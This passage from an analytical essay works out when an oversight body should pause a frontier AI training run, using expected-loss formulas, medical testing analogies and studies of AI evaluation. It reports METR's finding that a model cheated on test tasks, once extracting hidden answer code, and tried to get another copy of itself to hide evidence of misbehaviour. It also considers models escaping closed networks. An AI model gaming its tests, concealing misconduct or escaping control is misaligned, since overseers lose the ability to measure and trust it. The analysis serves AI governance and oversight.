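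In the base case, without a review, the body's best choice at p = 5% is to let the run continue, at an expected loss of 50 units. A review that took no time and caused no loss itself would reduce the expected loss to 14.5. The value of information is the difference, 35.5 units, and the pause is worth having as long as it causes a smaller loss than that.

If the review catches only half the dangerous runs, the lower threshold rises to 2.9% and the upper one falls to 14%. The upper threshold moves further because at high probabilities most of the expected loss from a pause comes from dangerous runs that the review misses. At p = 20%, the body should then order a definitive halt at once, because if it paused and waited for the review, a tenth of all such runs would resume while still dangerous.

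### Testing before treatment in medicine

Doctors have used this reasoning since the 1970s. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer began with a single threshold, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without further testing. When one last, imperfect test is available, there are two thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. Setting c to zero in the formulas above gives the same two thresholds, which are 1.1% and 47% in the training run example.

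The gap between the thresholds depends on the test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on tuberculosis, reports figures for hospital patients with HIV in South Africa. If no test is available, a doctor should treat an unstable patient for suspected tuberculosis of the lungs at a probability of 3.4%. With a rapid genetic test, the doctor should test above 0.08% and treat without testing only above 23%. For a stable patient, for whom a mistake would do less harm, the treatment threshold is 80% without the test. With it, the doctor should test above 8% and treat without testing only above 97%. In both cases, a good test justifies some action on far weaker evidence than treatment alone would need.

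The same review found that most doctors said they would not treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations put the threshold at around 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about causing a death by treating a healthy person than about allowing one by not treating a sick person. Members of an oversight body may likewise feel worse about stopping a harmless project than about letting a dangerous one continue. If so, they would probably wait for much more evidence than the formula requires.

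However, the disease usually continues during the hour or few days that testing takes, and the patient doesn't have to put normal life on hold. The medical version of the argument therefore supports starting a review on weak evidence more directly than it supports a pause.

### When a review has no value

A review helps only if it is more likely to report danger when danger is present than when it is absent. If it reported danger in half of dangerous runs and half of safe ones, s and r would both be 0.5. At p = 5%, the expected loss from a pause would then be 77.5 units, and the body would do better to skip the review and let the run go on. This could happen if the reviewers had only a vague worry and no test that could settle it.

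A review's result must also be able to change what the oversight body does. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) works out when nurses in Burkina Faso should test feverish patients for malaria. In the rainy season, malaria caused about 63% of fevers in children under five. The upper threshold, above which it is better to treat without testing, was only 3.2% for these children. A negative test could not have made it right to withhold treatment, so the paper recommends treating them without a test. Earlier studies had found that some health workers gave malaria drugs even after a negative result, which makes the test pointless for a different reason. A review is pointless for the same reason if the oversight body would keep the run stopped whatever the review found.

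At p = 5%, the review in the training run example meets this condition. A bad result raises the probability of danger to 32%, above the 9.1% needed for a halt, and a good result lowers it to 0.6%. At p = 0.5%, even a bad result would raise it only to 4.3%, so the body would let the run continue either way and would have no reason to order a review.

A review can cost too much to be worthwhile even when its result might change the decision. For older children and adults in the rainy season, Bisoffi and colleagues put the probability of malaria at about 25%, inside the range where testing was worthwhile on medical grounds alone. But once they included financial costs, the test was worth at most €0.64 and cost €0.71. In the training run example, the pause is not worthwhile at any probability of danger once its cost, c, exceeds about 73 units.

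Finally, the result has to arrive in time. A month-long review is no use against a harm that would happen in the first week, unless something prevents the harm while the reviewers work.

### Reviewing while training continues

In the comparison so far, everything learned from the review counts as a benefit of the pause. This is a mistake if the review could have gone ahead without a pause. Outside testers can examine a saved copy of the model while the original run continues. The body then has a fourth option, which is to order the review and leave the run alone until the results are in.

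Let f be the share of the loss L that would occur before the review ended if the run were not paused. When the run is dangerous and the review catches it, the body stops it late and a loss of fL has already happened. When the review misses the danger, the whole of L follows. The expected loss is

p(fsL + (1 − s)L) + (1 − p)rC.

Subtracting this from the expected loss of pause and review leaves c − pfsL. So the pause is better only when

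pfsL > c.

The left-hand side is the harm that the pause itself prevents. It includes s because, if the review clears a dangerous run, the same harm will probably follow once training resumes, and the three-week pause will have achieved very little.

At p = 5% and f = 10%, review without a pause has an expected loss of 19.0 units, slightly better than the 19.5 for review with a pause, because the pause prevents 4.5 units of expected harm but adds 5 units of loss. If f is 50%, review without a pause has an expected loss of 37, and the pause is clearly better. The expected losses are equal when f is about 11%.

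The value of f also determines how weak the evidence for a pause can be. With all four options available, these are the probabilities of danger at which a pause is the best choice:

| Share of the loss that comes before the review ends (f) | Range of p in which a pause is best |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 11% to 45% |
| 10% | 5.6% to 45% |
| 25% | 2.2% to 45% |
| 50% | 1.6% to 45% |

The 1.6% threshold therefore holds only if f is above about a third, or if the review requires a pause. If f is 5%, justifying a pause takes a higher probability of danger than justifying a definitive halt does when the body has only two options. The weak evidence would still justify a review, which demands much less of a developer than a pause.

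This is a serious gap in the case for provisional pauses, and it is easy to miss because people tend to talk about "a pause for review" as though a pause and a review always went together. Supporters have two replies.

A review may be less accurate when the run continues. The reviewers study a copy from the day of the alarm, but by the time they report, the model has had several more weeks of training and may have abilities that the copy lacked. If this reduces the share of dangerous runs they catch from 0.9 to 0.8, the expected loss of review without a pause at f = 10% rises from 19.0 to 23.5, and pausing becomes the better choice. A fairly small loss of accuracy is enough to change the result because each missed danger does so much harm. The reviewers could examine newer copies as they go, but each new copy would leave them less time for the slower tests.

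The other reply is that a pause gives the developer a reason to answer reviewers faster. A review depends on what the developer tells the reviewers. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a paper on regulating technologies whose effects are unknown, points out that scientists and private laboratories often know most about a technology's harms but disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, which leaves them little reason to report honestly. If training continues during the review, a developer loses nothing by answering slowly. During a pause, every day costs it money, so it will want to hand over anything that might clear the model. A pause doesn't remove the developer's reason to hide evidence against the model.

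The paper proposes combining a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments, because this does not rely on the developer's honesty. A hard limit on training runs would be triggered by their size, and would stop many harmless runs.

A body might do better with partial restrictions. It could let training continue but cut the model off from outside networks, forbid staff to use it for other work and tighten security on the saved copies. Suppose these measures add a loss of 1 unit and reduce f from 50% to 5%. At p = 5%, the review with restrictions would have an expected loss of 17.75 units, compared with 19.5 for a full pause. Restrictions may not work this well, and a body that had just seen a model break out of a closed network would be right to doubt that they do. But anyone proposing provisional pauses should have to explain why less disruptive measures would not be enough.

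### Which harms would come before the review ended

The value of f depends on the kind of danger and the stage of the run. Test results don't give f directly, so the following discussion is based on reasoning about how each danger works.

An escape during training is the clearest case for a pause. In the later rounds of training, developers often have the model carry out tasks with software tools, so it can act during the run. Stopping the run removes that opportunity at once. Suppose the run has ten weeks left, the review takes three, and an escape can happen only during training, with equal probability each week. Then f is 30%, and at p = 5% the pause prevents 13.5 units of harm at a cost of 5. If the risk grows as the model becomes more capable, most of it would come in the last weeks and f would be lower. f would also be low in the long first stage of training, when the model mostly learns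 to predict text and takes no actions.

Theft of the model's parameters (its weights) can also happen on any day, and nobody can take back a stolen copy, so its f may be high. But copies that already exist stay on the developer's computers when training stops, and a thief can still steal them. A pause prevents this harm only if the order also makes the developer lock those copies away, or if the dangerous abilities would come from the remaining training. The body should therefore count only the part of f that the pause would remove when it calculates whether the pause is justified.

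Internal use raises the same difficulty. A company may let its staff use an unfinished model to write software or help with research long before it sells the model. If the model writes flawed or sabotaged code, the harm can start immediately and f may be very high. Stopping the training run would not prevent this harm, because staff could keep using the last saved copy, so the order would have to cover use as well as training.

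Misuse after release is at the other extreme. A criminal who wants a chatbot's help with a weapon generally has to wait until the company releases it. If the release is four months away and the review takes three weeks, f is close to zero and pausing the training run achieves almost nothing. The body could forbid release until the review ends, which costs the developer nothing unless the review runs past the planned date. Alaga and Schuett's scheme stops training and release together, but only stopping release matters for this danger. Towards the end of a run, when release might be days away, a ban on release becomes more urgent and more expensive.

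A single alarming result may point to several of these dangers. If a model performs well on a test of biological weapons knowledge, the most likely route to harm is misuse after release, but someone might steal the model first. If 40% of the total loss would come through a route where f is 30%, and the rest through routes where f is zero, the overall f is 12%. At p = 5%, this is only just above the level at which a pause becomes worthwhile. The body would have to be quite sure of its estimates to prefer a pause to a review, and it is unlikely to be that sure.

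### The value of keeping a choice open

Supporters of pauses could use a related idea from economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. Building is hard to undo, while land left alone can still be built on later. If people will learn more about what the land is worth, they have an extra reason to wait, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher called this extra benefit of waiting quasi-option value.

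*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a simple version with two periods. Suppose building now brings in 3 units in the first period. In the second period, the built-up land has a 60% chance of bringing in 10 units and a 40% chance of losing 10. Building now is worth 5 units on average (3 + 6 − 4). Someone who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only 2 units, the average result of building in the second period, and would build now. But someone who waits and learns the outcome first will build only if it is a gain, and can expect 6 units, so waiting is better. The quasi-option value is 4 units, the amount by which the chance to learn raises the value of waiting.

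An irreversible action can still be better than waiting. If building now brought in 5 units in the first period, for example, it would be worth 7 in total, which is more than waiting would be worth. Quasi-option value corrects for forgetting that people will know more later. Adding it to a calculation that already includes the review, such as the one for pause and review, would count the same benefit twice.

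*Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the cost-benefit analysis guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a narrower measure that compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments. In the wilderness example, this gives 6 − 5, or 1 unit. The chapter also stresses that delay gains nothing when the uncertainty cannot be resolved. A pause during which nobody ran any tests would therefore have no quasi-option value, however dangerous the model might be.

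It is fairly clear which choice is irreversible with a wilderness, but less clear with climate change, as the OECD chapter explains. A government that waits for better science before cutting emissions avoids spending money that it cannot get back. But warming continues while it waits, and that may be irreversible too. So both waiting and cutting emissions now can be defended as the cautious policy.

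A training run has the same problem. A stolen or escaped model may be impossible to recover, so letting the run continue can remove the option of stopping in time. A definitive halt can remove the option of restarting, for example if the developer's engineers leave for other companies. A provisional pause can keep both options open, which is its appeal, but only if the developer can return to where it was before the pause. Any permanent damage from a short pause belongs in c, and if the damage is large, the pause is itself partly irreversible.

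There is little evidence on the size of quasi-option value. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them, but that this uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forests were worth to people in other countries. If training runs are similar, an oversight body would gain more from better estimates of L and C than from refining its account of the benefits of waiting.

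### Harms that people can learn about only through use

The case for a provisional pause assumes that a review can find the danger without letting it happen. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases where information arrives independently of development from those where only development produces it. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land, but an oil company cannot be sure how much oil lies off the coast of California until it drills some wells. When only development can provide the answer, nobody learns anything by waiting, and the case for some early development is stronger.

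Two recent papers on AI disagree on this point. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it will be unable to give it up. Society learns about the risk as time passes without a disaster, at the same speed however many industries have adopted the technology. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows.

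In their illustration, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20%, and a disaster would take twenty years to arrive on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should ideally take about forty years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost sixty if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower for the more productive technology because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay takes away little of the long-run benefit when growth is fast. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage.

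Supporters of slowing AI down can reasonably cite this result, but it only weakly supports a short pause in training. The paper is about how quickly industries adopt a technology over decades. In its illustration, three weeks without a disaster would lower the chance that the technology is disastrous from 20% to 19.95%. A pause that short is useful only if people use it to investigate, and the model does not include investigation.

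In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans replied to an earlier version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper. He uses the term "lab learning" for the kind of learning they assume, and contrasts it with learning by doing. In his main model, a regulator discovers a harm only if people are using the technology, and wider use makes the harm more likely to show up. If the regulator can withdraw the technology afterwards, wide use at the start is often the best policy, even when the technology looks slightly more likely to do harm than good.

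For example, suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 unit in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does 4 units of damage in each period. If the regulator could learn nothing from its use, nobody should use it, because the expected damage of 1.2 units is more than the benefit. But if everyone uses it in the first period, the regulator finds out whether it is harmful and can withdraw it if so. The expected loss in the first period is 0.2 units. There is a 70% chance that the technology is safe and brings another unit in the second period, which has an expected value of 0.63 units if later benefits count for 10% less. Trying it is therefore better than banning it by 0.43 units.

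If nobody could withdraw the technology, the harmful version would keep doing damage in the second period, and full adoption would have an expected loss of 0.38. Gans accepts that irreversibility calls for caution and finds that it should slow down a regulator optimistic about the technology. A pessimistic regulator may still want some early use to learn from. Both papers therefore favour caution when adoption is irreversible and the technology seems likely to be worth having. They differ mainly over whether anyone learns anything by waiting.

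The answer probably depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, mentions harms from misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. These depend on how millions of people respond to AI, which no laboratory test can show in advance, so a three-week review of a saved model would have a very low s for them. They also come almost entirely after release, so f is close to zero. Both are reasons not to pause a training run over these harms.

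Most dangers that would trigger a provisional pause are different, because testers can look for them before a model is released to the public. They can see whether it breaks out of a closed network or finds security holes in software. Letting a model escape would be an unacceptable way to learn how much damage it does. An escaped model also doesn't fit Gans's reversible case well, because a regulator might be unable to withdraw it. Gans treats the 2023 open letter as a call for a pause in AI adoption, although the letter asked for a pause in training. His objection is strong against delaying the use of ordinary AI products, but much weaker against a brief pause to test one alarming model.

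Some evidence about a training run may come only from more training. Suppose an early copy of the model escapes in three attempts out of forty. Reviewers would like to know whether this behaviour becomes more common or fades as training continues, and they cannot find out by studying a copy that is no longer being trained. As Fisher and Hanemann argue for land, the policy implications then depend on how much development is needed to get the information. An oil company, for example, can drill one exploratory well without building an oilfield. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style article, Gans recommends small experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, as an alternative to pausing AI development.

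A review could combine a pause with limited further training. The body would pause the main run and let the developer train one copy for a few more days on an isolated network, with the reviewers watching. This would reveal some of what continuing the full run would have revealed, at much lower risk. But it would take chips and staff, and a very large model needs much of the original equipment even for a few days of training. It would also be unwise if the fear is that the model can break out of isolated networks.

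## How weak the evidence can be before the argument proves too much

With the base figures, a pause for review can be worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 1.6%, at least when the review requires a pause. Supporters may find that uncomfortably low, because almost any worrying sign could push a run past it and some runs might start above it. How serious this is depends partly on what people mean by saying that a pause needs "weaker evidence".

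### Low probability and poor evidence

"Weaker evidence" can mean a lower probability of danger, so that the body deciding on a pause acts at 5% instead of waiting for 30%. It can also mean evidence of poorer quality, such as a test that nobody has repeated, a second-hand account of a test, or a warning from someone who would gain from the pause.

The likelihood ratio connects the two meanings. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a run is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the run is harmless. To use it, the body converts its prior probability into odds, multiplies them by the ratio and converts the result back. A prior probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and a ratio of 5 changes them to 5 to 99, or about 5%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

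Poor quality moves the ratio towards 1. Suppose that half of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones can break out of a closed network, and that a sound test always shows whether a model can. A reported escape then has a ratio of 50 and raises p from 1% to 34%. But if one test in ten is set up wrongly and reports an escape whatever the model does, tests will report escapes for 55% of dangerous models and 10.9% of harmless ones. The ratio is then only about 5, and p rises to about 5%. The ratio falls this far because, among harmless models, faulty tests report about ten times as many escapes as sound tests do.

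A second test could resolve much of this doubt. If another team builds its own version, with the same one-in-ten chance of an unrelated fault, a second failure raises p to about 20% and a pass lowers it to about 0.5%. Another body might reach 5% after months of careful testing, with some doubt left that no available test can reduce. The expected loss from letting the run continue is 50 units in both cases, but only the body that hasn't repeated its test would learn much from a review. So the argument for provisional pauses is stronger when the evidence is poor than when the probability is merely low.

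### A biology trial that fits two readings

Real evidence about AI rarely comes with known error rates. A common fear is that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, will help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Tests on a computer look alarming. One of OpenAI's models beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

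Laboratory work may be different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with LLMs. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

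If LLMs are dangerous in this way, the group that had them should have succeeded much more often. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with LLMs and 18.8% without, and outside forecasters expected 27% and 12%, so both expected LLMs to roughly double the rate. The actual rates were about the same, as we would expect if LLMs are harmless in this respect.

But so few people finished that the result is weak evidence. With nine finishers, a split of four and five is only about 2.4 times as likely if LLMs made no difference as it is if they doubled the odds of finishing. Someone who started out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still think there is about a 30% chance that LLMs doubled the odds.

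Someone who heard only that the trial found "no significant difference" should change their mind even less. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it would have missed one about 64% of the time. A report of no significant difference is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely when there is no effect as when the odds double. Second-hand evidence can be weaker in this way because the person passing it on has left out the numbers.

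One task, growing cells, points in the other direction. 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That result is roughly four times as likely if LLMs doubled the odds of success as if they made no difference. However, the researchers had named the three-task sequence as their main outcome in advance, and searching several tasks for the most alarming result will often turn one up by chance.

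A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLMs multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes both no effect and the doubling that forecasters expected. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect but sees signs of modest help.

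An oversight body worried about a model trained in 2026 would learn even less from this trial, because it used models from mid-2025 and its participants may not have used them as effectively as possible. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Even a clearly bad result would mostly concern misuse after release, which a pause in training does little to prevent.

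### Three measurements of one model

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

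| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours is about level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The main danger at the upper end would be a model that could do AI research without people. Such a model should complete very long tasks even when it can't cheat, and a less capable one should fail them. We can't tell from the cheating which kind of model this is, because a weak model might cheat when it can't solve the task and a strong one might cheat because it's quicker. The 270-hour figure should therefore raise the probability of this danger very little.

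METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI, an interested party, and judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. OpenAI also had a legal right to block any conclusions that depended on private information, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

A right to block reports can keep alarming ones from appearing, so the absence of a report should count as a mild sign of danger. The right does not by itself make a reassuring report less reliable, because it does not make a dangerous model more likely to receive one. Pressure to soften reports would be worse, since it could turn an alarming report into a reassuring one.

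The cheating is more informative about another danger, that a model will break rules and conceal it. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. That position is consistent, but an oversight body could easily go further and count both misbehaviour and its absence as evidence of danger, which would give it a reason to pause every run. This would be inconsistent, because if misbehaviour raises p, its absence must lower p, at least slightly.

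### When every run is already above the threshold

A body might also want to pause every run because it thinks that frontier runs are fairly dangerous to begin with. The likelihood ratio that it needs from the evidence depends heavily on this prior probability:

| Prior probability of danger | Ratio needed for a pause (1.6%) | Ratio needed for a definitive halt if a pause is not available (9.1%) |
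|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 3.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| 2% | None | 4.9 |
| 5% | None | 1.9 |

At a prior of 1%, a sign of danger that is only 1.7 times as common in dangerous runs is enough to justify a pause. At 2%, the body needs no sign of danger. Continuing a run has an expected loss of 20 units and pausing it has an expected loss of 16.8, so the body should pause every frontier run, including those that nobody has complained about.

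This is not absurd, since regulators routinely keep new medicines off the market until they have reviewed the evidence, even if they have found nothing wrong with them. But the argument then supports checking everything in advance, and someone who accepts it no longer needs to claim that weak evidence justifies a pause.

Often the checks would not require a pause either. If only a tenth of the harm would occur before the review ended, reviewing every run while training continued would have an expected loss of 13.6 units at a prior of 2%, which is lower than the expected loss from pausing. The body could also test every run first and pause only those that failed. If a test catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, a pass lowers the probability that a run is dangerous from 2% to 0.2%.

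In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a law under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would begin whether or not the model had shown any sign of danger. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reports that the responsible agency could extend the wait, and that part of the purpose is to give researchers time to study the model. Amodei does not favour a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

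The proposal makes sense under the formula. Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. Harm could begin as soon as a company uses a new model to develop its successor, so much of the loss might come before a review ended. The delay also leaves the model available for other uses. A high prior therefore supports this narrow delay better than stopping every training run.

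Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version for itself, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model to make future models more capable, and it says it may lengthen the wait. Mynavi News reports that safety and security research can continue during the wait if the company has found the model safe for internal use. Anthropic has also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks without any incident.

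A three-week review would not fit into two weeks, but 60 to 90 days would leave time for several. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who thinks the proposed waits still allow AI to advance too fast. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work and that outsiders cannot see whether it keeps to the 14 days. A law could require outside inspectors to check the waiting period, but the boundary between safety research and other research would probably remain hard to police.

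Supporters who don't want to pause every run can require specific, checkable evidence about the run in question. This requirement overrides the formula whenever the prior is above the threshold. Refusing to pause without such evidence increases the expected loss by only 3.2 units a run at a prior of 2%, but by 30.5 units at 5%. The requirement is easy to defend when people disagree about the prior and nobody can show who is right, but much harder to defend for a body that firmly believes 5% of frontier runs are dangerous.

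### Renewing a pause after an inconclusive review

In the base case, every review is conclusive and moves p from 5% to either 32% or 0.6%. The measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol show that even a careful test may be inconclusive. If inconclusive reviews are equally common for dangerous and harmless runs, they leave p at 5%.

The body then faces the same choice as before. It can't recover the 5 units lost in the pause, so the calculation that favoured the first pause, with 19.5 units against 50, favours another. The same could happen after each later review. Twenty pauses would lose 100 units, as much as a definitive halt of a harmless run, even though p never reached the 9.1% that would justify a definitive halt if a pause were not available.

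This reasoning wrongly assumes that the next review is as likely to succeed as the first. If a review is inconclusive, the body must choose between a definitive halt and letting the run continue, and at p = 5% the better choice has an expected loss of 50 units. A clear result reduces that loss by 35.5 units on average. Since another pause adds a loss of 5 units, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a clear result is above about 14%.

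An inconclusive review is a sign that reviews may be unable to settle the question. Suppose reviews can settle only half of all such questions, with an 80% chance of success each time. The first review then has a 40% chance of a clear result, so the pause is worthwhile. If it fails, the chance for a second review drops to 13%, and the body should not pause again. If reviews could settle 90% of such questions, up to three pauses would be worthwhile but a fourth would not. Repeating a failed test usually doesn't justify another pause, though a new kind of test can.

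After an inconclusive review, the body's decision should depend on p, the probability that the run is dangerous. If p is 5%, the body should let the run continue despite the remaining risk. If p is 20%, well above the 9.1% threshold, it should order a definitive halt. A rule that always releases the run after an inconclusive review therefore limits renewals but leads to some bad decisions when p is high.

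Inconclusive results may also be more common when a model is dangerous, because a model that can recognise a test might spoil it. OpenAI told METR of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If reviews were inconclusive for 40% of dangerous runs and 20% of harmless ones, an inconclusive result would raise p from 5% to 9.5%, just enough for a definitive halt. A body could easily abuse this reasoning to justify a halt after a review that had found nothing. It should therefore have evidence from earlier reviews that dangerous runs are more often inconclusive before relying on this reasoning.

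A good safeguard is to name a test before the pause begins, along with the results that would lift the pause or confirm the danger. For GPT-5.6 Sol, evaluators could repair the tasks that the model had exploited and run them again. If the body can't name any test that might settle the matter in the time available, it has little reason to pause and should decide on the evidence it has.

The biology trial shows how hard this requirement can be to meet. Its laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and reliably detecting a doubling would require many more participants, so such a trial could not fit into a pause of a few weeks. People can at least agree beforehand on what the results would mean. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future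 trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs. Their risk estimates moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that any such test can be good enough. Common Dreams reports their argument that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose in future. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with a regulator's approval. Their argument seems too pessimistic about narrow questions, such as whether a model can escape a particular network, but it is much more convincing about how a model would behave in situations that testers cannot recreate. Reviews of such dangers would rarely give clear results, so the case for a provisional pause would be weak even if the case for a much longer halt were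 strong.

### Alarms from rivals

The easier it is to obtain a pause, the more a company can gain by raising an alarm about its competitors. After Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of temporarily pausing AI development, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a post on a personal blog, said that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. A convenient warning may still be true, but it is poor evidence if the company would say the same about a harmless model.

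Suppose an honest source reports half of dangerous runs and a tenth of harmless ones, so its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 5. A rival with the same information reports all of those runs, plus half of the runs it has no concerns about. The rival therefore reports 75% of dangerous runs and 55% of harmless ones, for a ratio of about 1.4. If p starts at 1%, an alarm from the honest source raises it to 4.8%, but an alarm from the rival raises it to only 1.4%, which is too low to justify a pause.

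A body that knows how often the rival exaggerates can safely ignore its alarms. A body that believes the rival will pause the run, and if the run is harmless, the expected loss is 15 units: 5 for the pause and 10 for the 10% chance of a mistaken definitive halt. The rival loses nothing by exaggerating. Lowering the body's threshold also gives rivals more reason to exaggerate, so alarms become less reliable just as the body begins to act on weaker ones. A fixed waiting period avoids this problem because no alarm can trigger it.

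Commercial interest can also make a company too relaxed about danger. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that his worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Common Dreams reports a similar complaint from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy organisation, who says the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm. That standard would almost never allow a pause on preliminary evidence. An oversight body should therefore be wary both of a developer's reassurance about its own model and of a rival's alarm.

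Requiring checkable evidence helps here too. If a rival has to submit a test that the body can run on a saved copy of the model, the rival's motives matter much less, because the body can check whether the model fails. The body could often run the test before ordering a pause. It should also ask how many tests the rival tried, since a rival could run fifty and submit only the one bad result, much as a careless reader of the biology trial might single out the cell-growing task.

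Competitors will rarely have access to a model that is still in training, so the most useful alarms will usually have to come from inside the developer. Amodei's proposals include giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. These evaluators could supply test results that a rival could not obtain, and they would gain less than a rival from exaggerating them.

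## What a short pause costs

The calculations so far have used a loss of 5 units for a provisional pause, one-twentieth of the loss from definitively halting a harmless run. Nobody has measured the actual loss. If it is much larger, the argument's second premise, that a short pause causes little loss when it is mistaken, is false.

A pause can cause some losses as soon as it starts, and others that grow the longer it lasts. Supporters expect a short pause to do little damage because it is short, but this is true only if the initial losses are small. Suppose a pause causes 2 units of loss as soon as the body orders it, and another unit for each week it lasts. A three-week pause then causes 5 units, as in the base case, and a one-week pause causes 3. If the initial loss were 30 units, the totals would be 33 and 31, so shortening the pause would hardly help.

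### Idle chips, restarts and schedules

Idle computing capacity is the easiest loss to price. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. The company trained the model on 2,048 chips, so stopping them would have wasted about $98,000 a day, or $2.1 million over three weeks. At the same price, stopping 100,000 chips would waste $4.8 million a day, or about $100 million over three weeks.

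This loss grows in proportion to the length of the pause. It will often be smaller than these figures suggest, because a developer can use the chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or do safety research. It also looks small beside the losses people fear from AI. If the 5 units in the base case stood for $100 million of idle chips, a miss would lose $20 billion and definitively halting a harmless run would lose $2 billion. Most people who worry about dangerous AI fear something much worse than a $20 billion loss. On their view, idle chips account for far less than 5 units, so anyone who thinks a short pause loses a lot has to point to other losses.

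Restarting a training run causes the same loss however long the pause lasts, but that loss is probably small. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, but the cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Engineers at large developers are used to restarting from a saved copy.

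Schedules can cause larger jumps in cost. A developer may have promised the chips to another team from a certain date, and if the next free slot is two months away, a three-week pause becomes a two-month one. A delay can also push a release past a customer's deadline or a rival's launch. The body could ask about such dates before it sets the length of a pause, though the developer would have a reason to exaggerate their importance.

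### Anthropic's six-week delay

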